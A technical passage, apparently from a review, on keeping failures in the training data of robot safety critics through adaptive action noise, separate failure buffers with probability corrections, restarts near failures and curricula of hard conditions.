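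Other methods respond to failures by adjusting something other than the noise level. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the strictness of a filter. The filter allows a proposed action if at least K of the most similar recorded actions were safe, and K changes with the agent's recent safety record. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) changes a penalty according to the gap between the measured safety cost and its limit. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) makes a search more cautious when violations exceed a tolerated rate.

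The rule below applies the same kind of feedback to action noise. It is constructed from these related methods, and nobody appears to have tested it, so its figures come from calculations, not experiments.

### Counting failures and changing σ

The designer first chooses a target failure rate, p*, and a window of n episodes. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Run n episodes with noise level σ and count the failures, k.
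2. Compute the observed failure rate with noise, p̂ = k / n.
3. Update the noise level: log σ ← log σ + η · (p* − p̂)
4. If σ is now outside the range from σ_min to σ_max, set it to the nearest limit.
5. Reset the count to zero.

The number η (eta) sets how strongly σ responds. Because the rule changes the logarithm, each update multiplies σ by a factor, and σ can never become negative. With p* = 10%, n = 50 and η = 2, the updates are:

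| Failures in 50 episodes | Observed rate with noise | Change in σ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | +22% |
| 2 | 4% | +13% |
| 5 | 10% | none |
| 8 | 16% | −11% |
| 15 | 30% | −33% |
| 50 | 100% | −83% |

With two failures, for example, the gap is 0.06, and e^(2 · 0.06) is about 1.13. The observed rate can be at most 10 percentage points below the target but up to 90 above it, so the cuts can be much larger than the increases, which suits a machine that excess noise can damage.

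σ increases slowly by comparison. If it starts at 0.02 and the robot never fails, it takes about eight windows, or 400 episodes, to reach 0.1. Starting low is still sensible, because *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a simulated hopping robot often stopped improving when it faced strong disturbances from the start. Across all the disturbances tested, adjusting their strength during training gave results 24.1% better than the next best method.

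The closest theoretical match is a rule that Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, analysed for any setting that makes a machine bolder or more cautious:

λ ← λ + η · (ε − loss)

Here λ is the setting, ε is the acceptable average loss, and each loss lies between 0 and 1. Taking λ as log σ, ε as p* and the loss as the observed failure rate gives the noise rule without its limits. When one adds up all the updates, the intermediate values of σ cancel, which leaves

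average observed rate = p* + (log σ_start − log σ_end) / (η · number of updates)

If σ rises from 0.05 to 0.2 over 100 updates, the average failure rate is 10% − 0.7% = 9.3%, or 465 failures in 5,000 episodes. As long as σ stays between its limits, the average must approach the target, whatever the robot or its surroundings do.

Lekeufack and colleagues used this argument to prove an upper bound on the average loss. The proof assumes that some setting is cautious enough to keep the average loss at or below ε. For a robot, this means the controller must fail in no more than 10% of episodes when σ is close to its minimum. If it fails more often, σ drops to σ_min and the failure rate stays above the target. If the noise enters before a very good filter, σ climbs to σ_max without producing enough failures to reach the target.

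### The one-fifth rule

This kind of feedback is much older than learned safety controllers. An evolution strategy searches for a better design by adding random noise of size σ to the current one and keeping the change if it helps. Many changes help when σ is tiny, but only slightly, and almost none help when σ is huge. The one-fifth success rule, which several researchers discovered independently around 1970, raises σ when more than a fifth of recent changes help and lowers it when fewer do.

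*Modellierung und Simulation der Dynamik von Fussgängerströmen* (2026), a German work on pedestrian flows, gives the classic settings for adjusting the noise level σ. The program counts successes over ten steps, then multiplies σ by 0.85 if fewer than a fifth of the steps succeeded and divides it by 0.85 if more than a fifth did. In this version, σ changes by the same factor however far the success rate is from a fifth.

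Later versions update σ after every trial. In the form that *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) describes, the program multiplies σ by a number F after a success and divides it by the fourth root of F after a failure. One success therefore cancels four failures, and σ stays steady when a fifth of the trials succeed. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) gives the general formula. If log σ changes by c₊ after a success and by c₋, a negative number, after a failure, the target success rate is

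c₋ / (c₋ − c₊)

A robot could also update σ after each episode. With a 10% target, the increases from nine safe episodes must offset the decrease from one failure. Adding 0.004 to log σ after each safe episode and subtracting 0.036 after each failure gives the same total change over 50 episodes as the earlier rule with η = 2. Updating after each episode responds sooner to a run of failures, but σ never stays constant long enough to measure the failure rate at one noise level.

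*Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) explains the choice of one fifth, which is unrelated to safety, as a compromise between the success rates that suit two test problems, one shaped like a sphere and the other like a narrow corridor.

*Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) proves that under the one-fifth rule, the success rate settles strictly below the target of one fifth as the search closes in on a solution. This happens because σ has to keep shrinking, and the rule shrinks it only while successes are too rare. For a safety controller that keeps improving, σ has to keep growing instead, and the rule raises it only while the observed failure rate is too low. If offsetting the improvement takes 5% more noise per window, the rule supplies that increase only when the observed rate is 2.4 points below target, so the rate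 settles at about 7.6% instead of 10%.

### Short windows and the rule of three

Fifty episodes give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the observed rate is

√( p · (1 − p) / n )

For p = 10% and n = 50, the standard error of the observed failure rate is 4.2 percentage points. A robot with a true rate of exactly 10% has two or fewer failures in about 11% of windows, and the rule then raises σ unnecessarily by at least 13%. Chance alone typically changes σ by about 8%. Later updates tend to correct such errors, because a σ that is too high leads to more failures, and the rule then lowers it.

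A window of 200 episodes halves the standard error to 2.1 points, but σ then changes a quarter as often. The policy may also have changed so much during the window that the count no longer describes its current behaviour.

Windows without any failures need special care. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

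p ≈ 3 / n

Under the *rule of three*, after n episodes without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 / n. Fifty clean episodes therefore rule out a rate of 10% but are compatible with any rate up to about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 clean episodes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so it is less reliable when the policy changes quickly.

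The same formula gives a minimum window length. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the robot fails at exactly the target rate p*, the window needs about 3 / p* episodes, which is 30 for a 10% target and 300 for a 1% target. With a 1% target and a window of only 50 episodes, 61% of windows would contain no failures even if σ were set correctly, and a single failure would give an observed rate of 2%.

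A low target also makes σ rise more slowly. At p* = 1% and η = 2, a window without failures raises σ by only 2%, so doubling σ takes 35 windows instead of four. The designer can restore the speed by raising η to 20, which keeps η · p* at 0.2. But then three failures in 50 episodes cut σ by 63%, so a rule with a low target needs longer windows and a limit on each cut.

### Delay and oscillation

How quickly σ settles depends on how steeply the failure rate rises with noise. Suppose that, near the target, raising σ by 10% raises the failure rate by about 3 points. With η = 2, each update removes 60% of the gap, so a rate of 18% falls to 13.2% after one update and 11.3% after two. With η = 4, each update removes 120% of the gap, so the rate overshoots the target, falling from 18% to 8.4% before it settles.

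Delay makes overshooting worse. The table shows the failure rate if each update uses the count from one window earlier, leaving out sampling error.

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| η = 2 | 13.0% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 9.4% | 8.7% | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| η = 4 | 13.0% | 13.0% | 9.4% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 11.6% | 15.7% |

With η = 2 the swings die out, but with η = 4 they grow until σ hits its limits.

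Overlapping windows cause delay. If the program updates σ every ten episodes using the last 50, four fifths of the count comes from earlier noise levels. Resetting the count after each update removes this delay. The controller adds another delay because extra failures improve the critic, which then prevents some later failures, but only after several more windows of training. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) describes a similar lag in training language models, where noise that suited a batch of hard problems carries over to a batch of easy ones.

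Control engineers would call the rule *integral control*, because σ depends on the sum of all past gaps. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) adds two terms to an integral rule that sets the weight of a safety cost. One is proportional to the current gap and damps oscillation, and the other responds to rising costs, so it can act before they pass the limit. The second term would be hard to use here because the difference between two 50-episode failure rates has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so σ would respond mostly to chance.

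The best η can also change during training. In the *SafeExplorer* noise test, falls rose more and more steeply as σ increased, so an η that keeps σ steady at low noise may make it oscillate at high noise. A very small η is also risky, because σ then falls too slowly when failures increase. When Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a square among pedestrians, the robot stayed safe if η was high enough but collided with people when η was close to zero.

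### Choosing the target

The target should depend on what the critic needs, and the buffer size gives a first estimate. At p* = 10%, a buffer of 500 episodes holds 50 failures on average. If 5% of those are collisions, it holds two or three. Holding ten collisions would take 200 failures, or a target of 40%, and most of those failures would be falls that the critic doesn't need.

A separate noise level for each kind of failure avoids this waste. Kumar (2021), in *Learning Control Policies for Fall Prevention and Safety in Bipedal Locomotion*, used this approach for pushes instead of action noise. In simulation, a 31-kilogram humanoid robot had to stay upright after a push to the torso lasting 0.2 seconds. For each of eight directions, the program stored a force Ω that the robot could withstand about 90% of the time. Each training push came from a random direction, with a force between 0.8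 · Ω and 1.1 · Ω. After every four rounds of training, the program updated each direction separately:

Ω ← α · Ω

The factor α was above 1 if the robot had stayed up in more than 90% of the trials from that direction, and below 1 otherwise. The program then reset the counts.

The robot trained in this way withstood pushes 50% stronger from the front and 38% stronger to the left than the other controllers could, including one trained on pushes of every strength. Kumar also found that the average reward could rise while the range of pushes the robot survived shrank, which is a reason to base the feedback on falls rather than reward. A robot learning to catch itself by stepping could no longer handle weaker pushes when its training pushes ranged from 0.9 · Ω to 1.0 · Ω. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) likewise advises keeping some easier cases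 in training when adding harder ones.

Kumar's method is the published method closest to the noise rule, because it adjusts the size of a disturbance based on the rate of falls. But Kumar used it to improve a balancing policy and had no safety critic whose accuracy could be measured.

Other methods aim for very different rates. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) adjusts the difficulty of a task to keep success between 40% and 60%, a range the researchers chose after trying several. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) varies the physics of a simulator as widely as it can while the policy keeps the success rate the designer requires. Lowering that rate allows more varied training, which can help the policy cope better with new conditions.

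These targets are all for training a task policy, so none is a good reason to choose a particular p* for a critic. The 10% in the worked example is only an illustration. A designer could compare several targets by training a critic at each one and testing all the critics on the same set of recorded failures.

### Total failures over a long run

A constant target makes the total number of failures grow in proportion to training. At 10%, a million episodes bring 100,000 failures.

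*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* takes the opposite approach and lets failures die out. Its designer sets a limit χ (chi) on the probability of failure per episode, and the program updates the filter's risk threshold from the failures it observed in the previous round of training:

threshold = (1 − γ) · (χ − observed failure rate)

With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3% and an observed rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the observed rate exceeds the limit, the threshold becomes negative and no action can pass. The robot then takes the least risky action it has sampled.

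The paper proves that if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, the total number of failures after T steps grows at most in proportion to

√( |S| · |A| · T )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible states and actions. Four times as much training only doubles this bound. The bound is useful only if |S| and |A| are finite, but a robot's joint angles can take infinitely many values. In the paper's experiments, simulated robots failed quite often at first, even with χ at zero, because the critic was still inaccurate. Their average failure rate dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes.

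The noise rule could use a falling target as well. Suppose the target in window number w is 10% divided by √w, with 50 episodes per window:

| Episodes so far | Total failures at a constant 10% | Falling target by then | Total failures with the falling target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 500 | 1% | 93 |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 993 |

The falling target prevents 98% of the failures over the longer run, but it brings back the original problem, because at 0.1% a buffer of the latest 500 episodes usually contains no failures. No target can both steadily supply new failures and make failures die out. The theorem bounds the number of failures, but it doesn't show that the critic still recognises danger once failures have stopped.

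Lowering the target failure rate over time makes sense if the robot and its surroundings no longer change much, because old failures then stay relevant and the program can store them separately. The window has to grow as the target falls, reaching about 3,000 episodes at a target of 0.1%.

A *failure budget* is more practical for an expensive machine. The designer decides how many failures are acceptable in total, and the program sets

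p* = failures left in the budget / episodes left

With a budget of 40 falls over 2,000 episodes, the target failure rate starts at 2%. If 25 falls happen in the first 500 episodes, 15 remain for the other 1,500, and the target drops to 1%. Once the budget is used up, the noise has to stay off. The designer may want to reserve some of the budget, because a later change to the robot could require new failures.

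The third option is to use a high target only in simulation, where failures waste little more than computing time. Feedback may not be needed there. Eisele and colleagues instead draw their noise levels at random from a fixed range. This always gives a mixture of mild and strong noise, but nothing corrects a badly chosen range. Simulated failures also help only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

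### Noise that resembles the policy's own errors

The failure rate can determine the size of the noise but not its shape. A walking robot could reach a 10% failure rate through random knee movements even if its real mistakes mostly involve the hips.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, fit the shape to the learner's errors. Their robots learn by copying a human, who rarely makes mistakes and therefore rarely shows how to recover from one. DART adds noise to the human's commands, and the human has to correct the resulting errors. To choose the noise, the program compares the action the robot would have taken in each recorded state with the human's action. Writing the difference as a column of numbers e, one for each control, it computes

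Σ̂ = average of e · eᵀ

With a single control, Σ̂ is the average squared error, and its square root is the noise level. With several, the matrix Σ̂ also records which controls have the largest errors and which errors tend to occur together. The program then scales the noise:

Σ = Σ̂ · α / (T · tr Σ̂)

T is the number of steps in a demonstration, tr Σ̂ is the sum of the average squared errors, and α is the total squared error the designer expects from the finished robot.

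Four people used the method to teach a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each gave ten demonstrations without noise and then 30 more under each condition. The robot succeeded 49% of the time after training without noise, 79% with noise that had three times the variance of the measured errors, and 72% with six times. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the human teachers. In simulated walking tasks, noise of the same size on every control did badly, which supports fitting the shape of the noise to the measured errors.

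The noise can be fitted to the direction of a robot's errors as well as their size. In *Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART* (2017), Laskey, Powers and colleagues trained a robot to find the corner of a sheet in a camera image. Ten demonstrations without noise showed that the robot's errors were larger horizontally than vertically, so the team made the noise wider horizontally and scaled it to an expected error of about 30 pixels. In *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), Oh, Sasaki and colleagues extended the idea to tasks with several equally good actions, and learned the noise level and the policy together.

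DART alone would not keep a safety critic supplied with failures. Its noise shrinks as the robot's errors shrink, so failures would disappear as the robot improves. A designer could combine the two methods by taking the shape from DART and the size from the failure rate:

Σ = σ² · Σ̂ / tr Σ̂

The failures would then resemble mistakes the policy is likely to make. But DART needs a teacher whose actions count as correct, and a robot learning by trial and error has none. Differences between recent versions of its policy might work instead, but this is untested.

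### When the failure rate misleads

The rule adjusts σ according to the number of failures, regardless of their cause. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of episodes without noise and 10% with it. The floor then gets wet, and the rates rise to 12% and 25%. The rule cuts σ by 26% in the next window and keeps cutting until σ reaches its minimum, because the failure rate is above the target even without noise. The buffer fills with slips, while the kinds of failure that only the noise produced disappear from it, and the critic may forget them.

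Cutting the noise may be reasonable, since it protects the robot. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar dilemma over how much a robot should explore when it keeps failing at a familiar task. One argument is that more exploration won't help and could erase what the robot has learned. The opposing argument is that a policy that performs poorly needs moderate exploration to improve. The system follows the first argument and multiplies the noise by 0.7 unless other warning signals are present.

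For a safety critic, the designer can use the noise-free failure rate to check whether noise caused the rise in failures. If the noise-free rate has risen too, the cause is the floor or the policy, not the noise. The designer can then hold σ steady, or lower it only as far as the hardware requires, and make the filter stricter while the critic learns about the new danger. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* adjusts a filter's switching threshold in this way. In the long run, its predicted safety bound fails on no more than a chosen share of steps.

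Obvious crashes can also count towards the target even though the critic learns nothing from them. If a robot has five failures in 50 episodes and the critic predicted four of them well in advance, the rule leaves σ unchanged, although only one failure was informative. The program could instead count only failures where the critic still rated the state as safe half a second earlier. But as the critic improves, that count falls towards zero and σ rises to its upper limit, so this version depends heavily on a sensible σ_max.

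Choosing training situations directly may work better than adjusting the noise. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, note that most training schedules adjust task difficulty but not the share of safety-critical experience. They use a safety critic's predictions to choose which terrain and which earlier random events a four-legged robot should practise. On the real robot, this reduced lower-leg collisions by 63% compared with a schedule based on learning progress, and it helped in all three training runs. However, because the choice depends on the critic, a danger the critic no longer predicts would get a low priority.

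The failure rate with noise can't measure progress, because the program adjusts σ to hold that rate near a target. Whether the controller becomes ten times safer and σ rises, or it gets worse and σ falls, the rate returns to 10%. Only episodes without noise show how safe the machine will be in use.

An experiment by Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, shows how far results with and without disturbances can diverge. They trained simulated walking robots while distorting the commands to the joints, and changed the probability q of a distortion according to performance:

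q ← q + η · (R̄_new − R̄_old)

R̄ is a smoothed average of the robot's test scores, and the program keeps q between 0 and 1. The distortions become more frequent when R̄ rises and less frequent when it falls. This rule has no target. Unless q reaches a limit, the updates add up to η times the total change in R̄, so q depends only on how much the robot has improved since the start.

The table shows the scores of a one-legged hopping robot, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. The test used the most harmful distortions the researchers could find. For comparison, they also trained a robot with a q that rose steadily.

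| Training steps | Adaptive q, no distortion | Adaptive q, distortion | Rising q, no distortion | Rising q, distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 100.2 | 87.9 | 95.1 | 30.7 |
| 2 million | 75.0 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 85.2 |
| 3 million | 97.5 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 79.1 |

Between one and two million steps, the robot with the adaptive q lost a quarter of its normal score, while its score under distortion hardly changed. Tests with distortion alone would not have revealed the decline. With the steadily rising q, the normal score fell throughout. Ayabe and colleagues explain that the replay buffer filled up with distorted episodes, which left too few examples of ordinary walking. These scores measure walking, not failure rates, but one of a safety controller's two failure rates could similarly worsen while the other hardly changes.

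The program therefore has to track both rates, and together they help to identify the cause of a change:

| Rate with noise | Rate without noise | Likely cause | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below target | Low | Noise too weak, or the filter is blocking it | Raise σ, and check where the noise enters |
| Above target | Low | Noise too strong | Lower σ |
| Above target | Rising | The surroundings or the policy changed | Hold σ or lower it to protect the machine, and tighten the filter |
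| On target | Rising | The controller is getting worse while σ falls | Stop lowering σ, and retest the critic on old failures |

To measure the second rate, the program can switch off the noise in a random fifth of all episodes and leave those episodes out of the count that sets σ. Mixing them in at random ensures that both rates describe the same policy. Noise-free episodes accumulate slowly. After 20 windows with 50 noisy episodes each, there are about 250 noise-free ones, and if none failed, the rule of three puts the noise-free failure rate below 1.2%.

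## Keeping or producing failures without noise

A program can also keep failures in its training data without adding noise to the machine's actions. It can store old failures separately and replay them at a fixed rate, which causes no new accidents. It can also produce new failures by starting episodes in difficult situations or by letting a different policy act.

### Separate buffers for failures

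If 1% of the records in a replay buffer are unsafe, about half of 64-record training batches contain no unsafe records. A designer can prevent this by keeping safe and unsafe records in separate buffers and drawing a fixed share of every batch from each. New safe records then can't push old failures out, and the share of failures in training no longer depends on how often the machine fails.

Lipton and colleagues train their fear model, which predicts whether a game-playing program is about to fail, on batches of half dangerous and half safe states. When an episode ends in failure, the last few states go into the danger buffer with the label 1, and the earlier states go into the safe buffer with the label 0. The danger buffer never discards a state, which is practical because failures are rare.

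Ju and colleagues use an even larger share of failures to train their Go2 critic, taking 80% of each batch from the unsafe buffer. An unsafe record's weight shrinks by a factor of 0.95 for each step it precedes the failure, so a state 25 steps before a fall has a weight of 0.28. The label of such an early state is less reliable because the robot might still have recovered.

Ju and colleagues report no experiment comparing the two buffers with a single one. They did compare the whole critic with their own version of SafeFall, a fall predictor designed for humanoid robots. They tested how well each predicted failures of a simulated Go2 under random pushes.

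| | Critic, flat ground | SafeFall, flat ground | Critic, uneven ground | SafeFall, uneven ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed failures | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning | 0.60 s | 0.24 s | 0.50 s | 0.34 s |

A critic that trains mostly on unsafe records should miss fewer failures and raise more false alarms, which fits these results. But the critic also combines five networks and gives more weight to the pessimistic ones, which would have the same effect. SafeFall labels only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe, which probably explains its shorter warning. The error rates are uncertain because the paper reports an overall accuracy of only 55% to 62% for both predictors, much lower than such error rates would produce.

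Replaying failures more often doesn't always help. Lipton and colleagues tried it with an ordinary DQN without a fear model, and the DQN did no better than before. They suggest that it also needed a danger zone, a stretch of states before each failure that are treated as dangerous. A likely reason is that the DQN learns from a replayed failure only that the last action was bad. The lower value estimate then spreads to earlier states one step per update, and only if the batches contain those states too. The fear model learns about the whole approach to the failure at once.

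This result comes from two toy tasks and a program that was learning to earn reward, so it isn't strong evidence against replaying failures to a safety critic. But it suggests that the unsafe buffer should contain the steps leading up to each failure as well as the final step.

Preserving knowledge of a danger doesn't guarantee that the task policy will avoid it. In the video game Asteroids, the fear model raised rewards and reduced lost lives. In Seaquest, the DQN with the fear model scored more points than the plain DQN but lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it learned to trade lives for points. A large enough reward can outweigh the fear model's penalty, whereas a safety filter would block the dangerous action.

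The network can also memorise a small unsafe buffer. Twenty failures with five states each give 100 dangerous states. If every batch of 64 includes 32 of them, each state appears in about a third of all batches, and the network may learn to recognise those particular states instead of what makes them dangerous. Testing the network on a few stored failures held out of training would reveal this.

### How balanced batches distort probabilities

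A critic trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states learns how likely a state is to be dangerous in that mixture. In use, dangerous states are much rarer, so the critic's output is too high.

Suppose 100 of a robot's 10,000 recorded states are dangerous, and a steep tilt appears in 90% of the dangerous states and 10% of the safe ones. In batches that are half dangerous and half safe, nine out of ten tilted states are dangerous, so the critic outputs 0.9 for a tilted state. But among all 10,000 states, the tilt appears in 90 dangerous states and 990 safe ones, so the true probability that a tilted state is dangerous is 90 / 1,080, or about 8%.

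The general correction uses odds, which are a probability p divided by 1 − p:

true odds = output odds · (odds of the true share / odds of the training share)

In the example, an output of 0.9 has odds of 9, the true share of 1% has odds of 1/99, and the training share of 50% has odds of 1. The true odds are 9/99, or about 0.09, which is again a probability of about 8%. The table shows how much the training share matters when the true share is 1%.

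| Critic's output | True probability, batches 50% unsafe | True probability, batches 80% unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 20% |

The correction never changes which of two actions looks riskier, so a filter can use the raw output if the designer adjusts the threshold. Without that adjustment, the filter may be far too strict. For a designer who wants to tolerate a risk of 5%, the right threshold for the raw output of a half-and-half critic is 0.84. A threshold of 0.05 would block every action with a true risk above about 0.05%.

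The true share must be the share of dangerous states, not of failed episodes. If one episode in 100 fails, each episode lasts 500 steps and the critic predicts failures up to 25 steps ahead, only about 0.05% of states are dangerous. An output of 0.9 from a critic trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states then means a risk of less than 0.5%. The share also falls as the task policy improves, so the program has to keep estimating it, preferably from episodes without action noise.

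Ju and colleagues write that their unsafe buffer helps keep the critic calibrated, which means that its predicted probabilities match how often failures happen. A fixed share of unsafe records in each batch does keep the meaning of the output from drifting as failures become rarer in new data. But with 80% unsafe batches, the output is far from a true probability, and they describe no correction. A single correction factor wouldn't be exact, because the weights on the unsafe records vary with the distance from the failure.

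Critics that learn by the recursive equation have a similar problem wherever the same action can turn out well or badly. Suppose an action fails 10% of the time, but training draws each of its failures nine times as often as each safe outcome. The critic then learns a risk of 50% and passes the error back to earlier states.

A designer can avoid the distortion by weighting each record by its class's true share divided by that class's share of the training data. If unsafe records have a true share of 1% but make up half of each batch, each unsafe record gets a weight of 0.02 and each safe one 1.98. The critic then learns true probabilities, and every batch still contains failures, but each failure has only a small influence.

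### What stored failures can't teach

Replaying records gives the critic no data on states the robot never reached. Suppose the Go2's unsafe buffer holds 95 falls and five collisions, and in all five collisions the opponent came from the front. Putting the collisions in a separate buffer would increase their share of each batch, but there would still be only five, none with an opponent coming from behind.

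Stored labels can also become wrong, because the labels in the fear model's buffers and in those of Ju and colleagues record what happened under the policy of the time. An early version of the Go2's policy may always have fallen from a state that a later version handles easily. The danger buffer still labels that state as dangerous, and balanced sampling replays it far more often than the newer safe records that contradict it. Stale data affects a recursive critic less, because training recomputes its targets with the current policy.

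In a simulator, the program could fix a wrong label by restarting from the stored state and letting the current policy act. Restarting this way can also produce new failures.

### Starting near the filter's weak points

Eisele and colleagues restart episodes inside their learned model of the machine. Their filter, part of a system called Dyna-SAuR, uses a network to set a boundary through the possible actions in each state, rather than scoring single actions. The filter moves any proposed action on the wrong side of the boundary to the nearest acceptable action.

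The network earns 1 point for every safe imagined step and loses 100 points if the machine fails or enters a region where the model is too uncertain. With a discount of 0.99, a critic's estimate of the total ranges from −100 for immediate failure to 100 for no failure at all. An estimate of zero corresponds to a failure after about 69 steps.

After each round of training, the program tests the filter in 1,000 to 2,000 imagined episodes and collects new starting states from those that fail. In Cart-Pole, it takes ten states from each failed episode, between 50 and 10 steps before the end. For the simulated walker, it takes five, between 100 and 20 steps before the end. These states are meant to be close enough to the failure to be difficult, but early enough that a better filter could still prevent it.

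| Where imagined episodes start | Cart-Pole | Walker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortly before an earlier failure | 30% | 45% |
| In episodes that earned a high reward | 65% | 45% |
| In the task's usual starting states | 5% | 10% |

The high-reward starts are meant to keep the filter from becoming too strict in the states that matter most for the task. Cart-Pole had more failures with only the usual starting states, which the researchers attribute to the missing failure starts. But that test also removed the high-reward starts, so it doesn't show how much each kind of start contributed.

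The failures the model predicts are realistic only where the model is accurate. In Cart-Pole, Eisele and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the true motion for a grid of states and actions. Every prediction inside the region the program treated as reliable had an error below 0.01, and the model was also accurate well beyond that region. They didn't report this check for the walker, whose motion is probably harder to predict because its feet make and break contact with the ground.

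The method also depends on the designer defining failure, for example as a pole tilted more than about 24 degrees. If the program instead had to learn what counts as failure from data without any failures, its imagined episodes would contain no failures either.

This method still needs noise at the start. The first version of the model trained on 30,000 recorded steps for Cart-Pole and 4 million for the walker, all collected without safety limits. A simple controller acted with pink noise, and a random action replaced every second one. The low failure counts in the results don't include failures from this stage. On a real machine, collecting the initial data could therefore be the most dangerous part of the method, unless the engineers already have suitable records.

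### Rehearsing hard conditions

The method in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the conditions of each episode instead of individual states. These conditions can include the starting state, the physics of the machine and its surroundings, and the definition of failure. In the paper's driving example, they are how hard the car can brake, which depends on the weather, and how fast it is approaching the car in front.

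Under some conditions, such as high speed on ice, every policy crashes. The program starts without a list of these conditions, and a crash doesn't prove that a condition is one of them, because a better policy might have avoided the crash. A single safe run does prove that a condition is manageable, because the method assumes that the same actions always have the same result.

The method, called Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), trains a classifier to predict which conditions are manageable. It then mixes three kinds of episodes. Some use conditions from the normal range, and others use conditions that the classifier still rates as unmanageable. The rest come from a rehearsal buffer of conditions that the program once handled safely but would probably fail under its current policy.

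The classifier trains on a mixture of stored successes and recent results, half of each by default. If a condition is equally common in both halves, but the policy has forgotten how to handle it and now always fails, the classifier's ideal output is 0.5 because the stored successes still count. A condition with no safe runs gets 0. The distortion from mixing the data is useful here because it keeps a weak policy's failures from making a manageable condition look impossible.

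In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to avoid falling through a narrow gap between two platforms. It quickly learned to stay safe on flat ground, and the classifier marked that region as solved. By the middle of training, a third of the episodes took place around the gap, and the robot eventually learned to recover there. Across the simulated tasks, FGE handled over 50% more of the difficult conditions than the best existing method.

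So and colleagues removed parts of the method in a driving task. Without the episodes that explored apparently unmanageable conditions, the policy handled far fewer of the difficult ones. Removing the rehearsal buffer had a smaller effect on difficult conditions, but the policy handled fewer of the easy ones, and training became unstable in another task. Rewarding an ordinary policy for reaching unfamiliar states helped only slightly, which suggests that novelty alone is a poor guide to which failures are worth practising.

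These experiments trained a policy only to avoid failure, much like a recovery policy, and didn't evaluate a safety critic. Practicing in conditions where failure is unavoidable wastes a policy's training time, but a critic needs some of these conditions to learn which states are unrecoverable. A designer using FGE to train a critic might therefore want to keep more of them. The method would also have to change for machines that respond unpredictably, because a single success could be due to chance and would no longer prove that a condition is manageable.

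### Searching for failures directly

A program can also search for the conditions or disturbances most likely to make the machine fail. This program can be a second network that learns to cause failures, like the one Oh and colleagues used to test their filters on a simulated quadruped.

An unrestricted search tends to find hopeless cases, such as an extreme snowstorm at high speed. So and colleagues compared FGE with a version of RARL, a 2017 method in which an opponent learns to choose the conditions the policy handles worst. RARL came second to FGE on difficult conditions in three of the five tasks. But it consistently did worst on the easy conditions that a policy trained on uniformly random conditions could handle.

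Another method in the comparison, SFL, prefers conditions with mixed results. It ranks each condition by

p · (1 − p)

where p is the current success rate. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time. Such conditions probably lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which is where a safety critic needs data. But the score is zero when the policy always fails, so the program gets no practice on conditions it has never survived. It is also zero when the policy always succeeds, so a danger that the policy now avoids reliably would disappear from the data, and the critic could forget it.

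A search changes the kinds of failures in the data as well as their number. So the odds correction for balanced batches no longer works, because it depends on the unsafe records being typical of failures in use. To recover true probabilities, the designer needs to test the critic on ordinary episodes and adjust its outputs to match the results.

### Letting a different policy act

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lets the recovery policy act in some training episodes. The records go into the replay buffer for the safety critic, the recovery policy and the filter, but the task policy doesn't learn from them. The buffer is large, so it also keeps earlier unsafe records and near misses.

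In a simple test, an object moves along a line and has to stay between −1 and 1. The reward is highest at −2 and 2, so the task policy always steers the object out of the safe region unless the filter brakes in time. With the full method, the object stayed safe in every episode that began in a recoverable state. When filtered task-policy episodes replaced the recovery-policy episodes, the share of safe episodes fell to an average of 83.9% over three training runs. The standard deviation was 27.9 percentage points, which would result if two runs were fully safe and the third was safe in only about 52% of episodes. In a second task with a simulated car, the same change lowered safety from 100% to 97.7%. Leaving out the recovery policy's episodes therefore seems to make training less reliable, though three runs are too few to estimate how often training fails.

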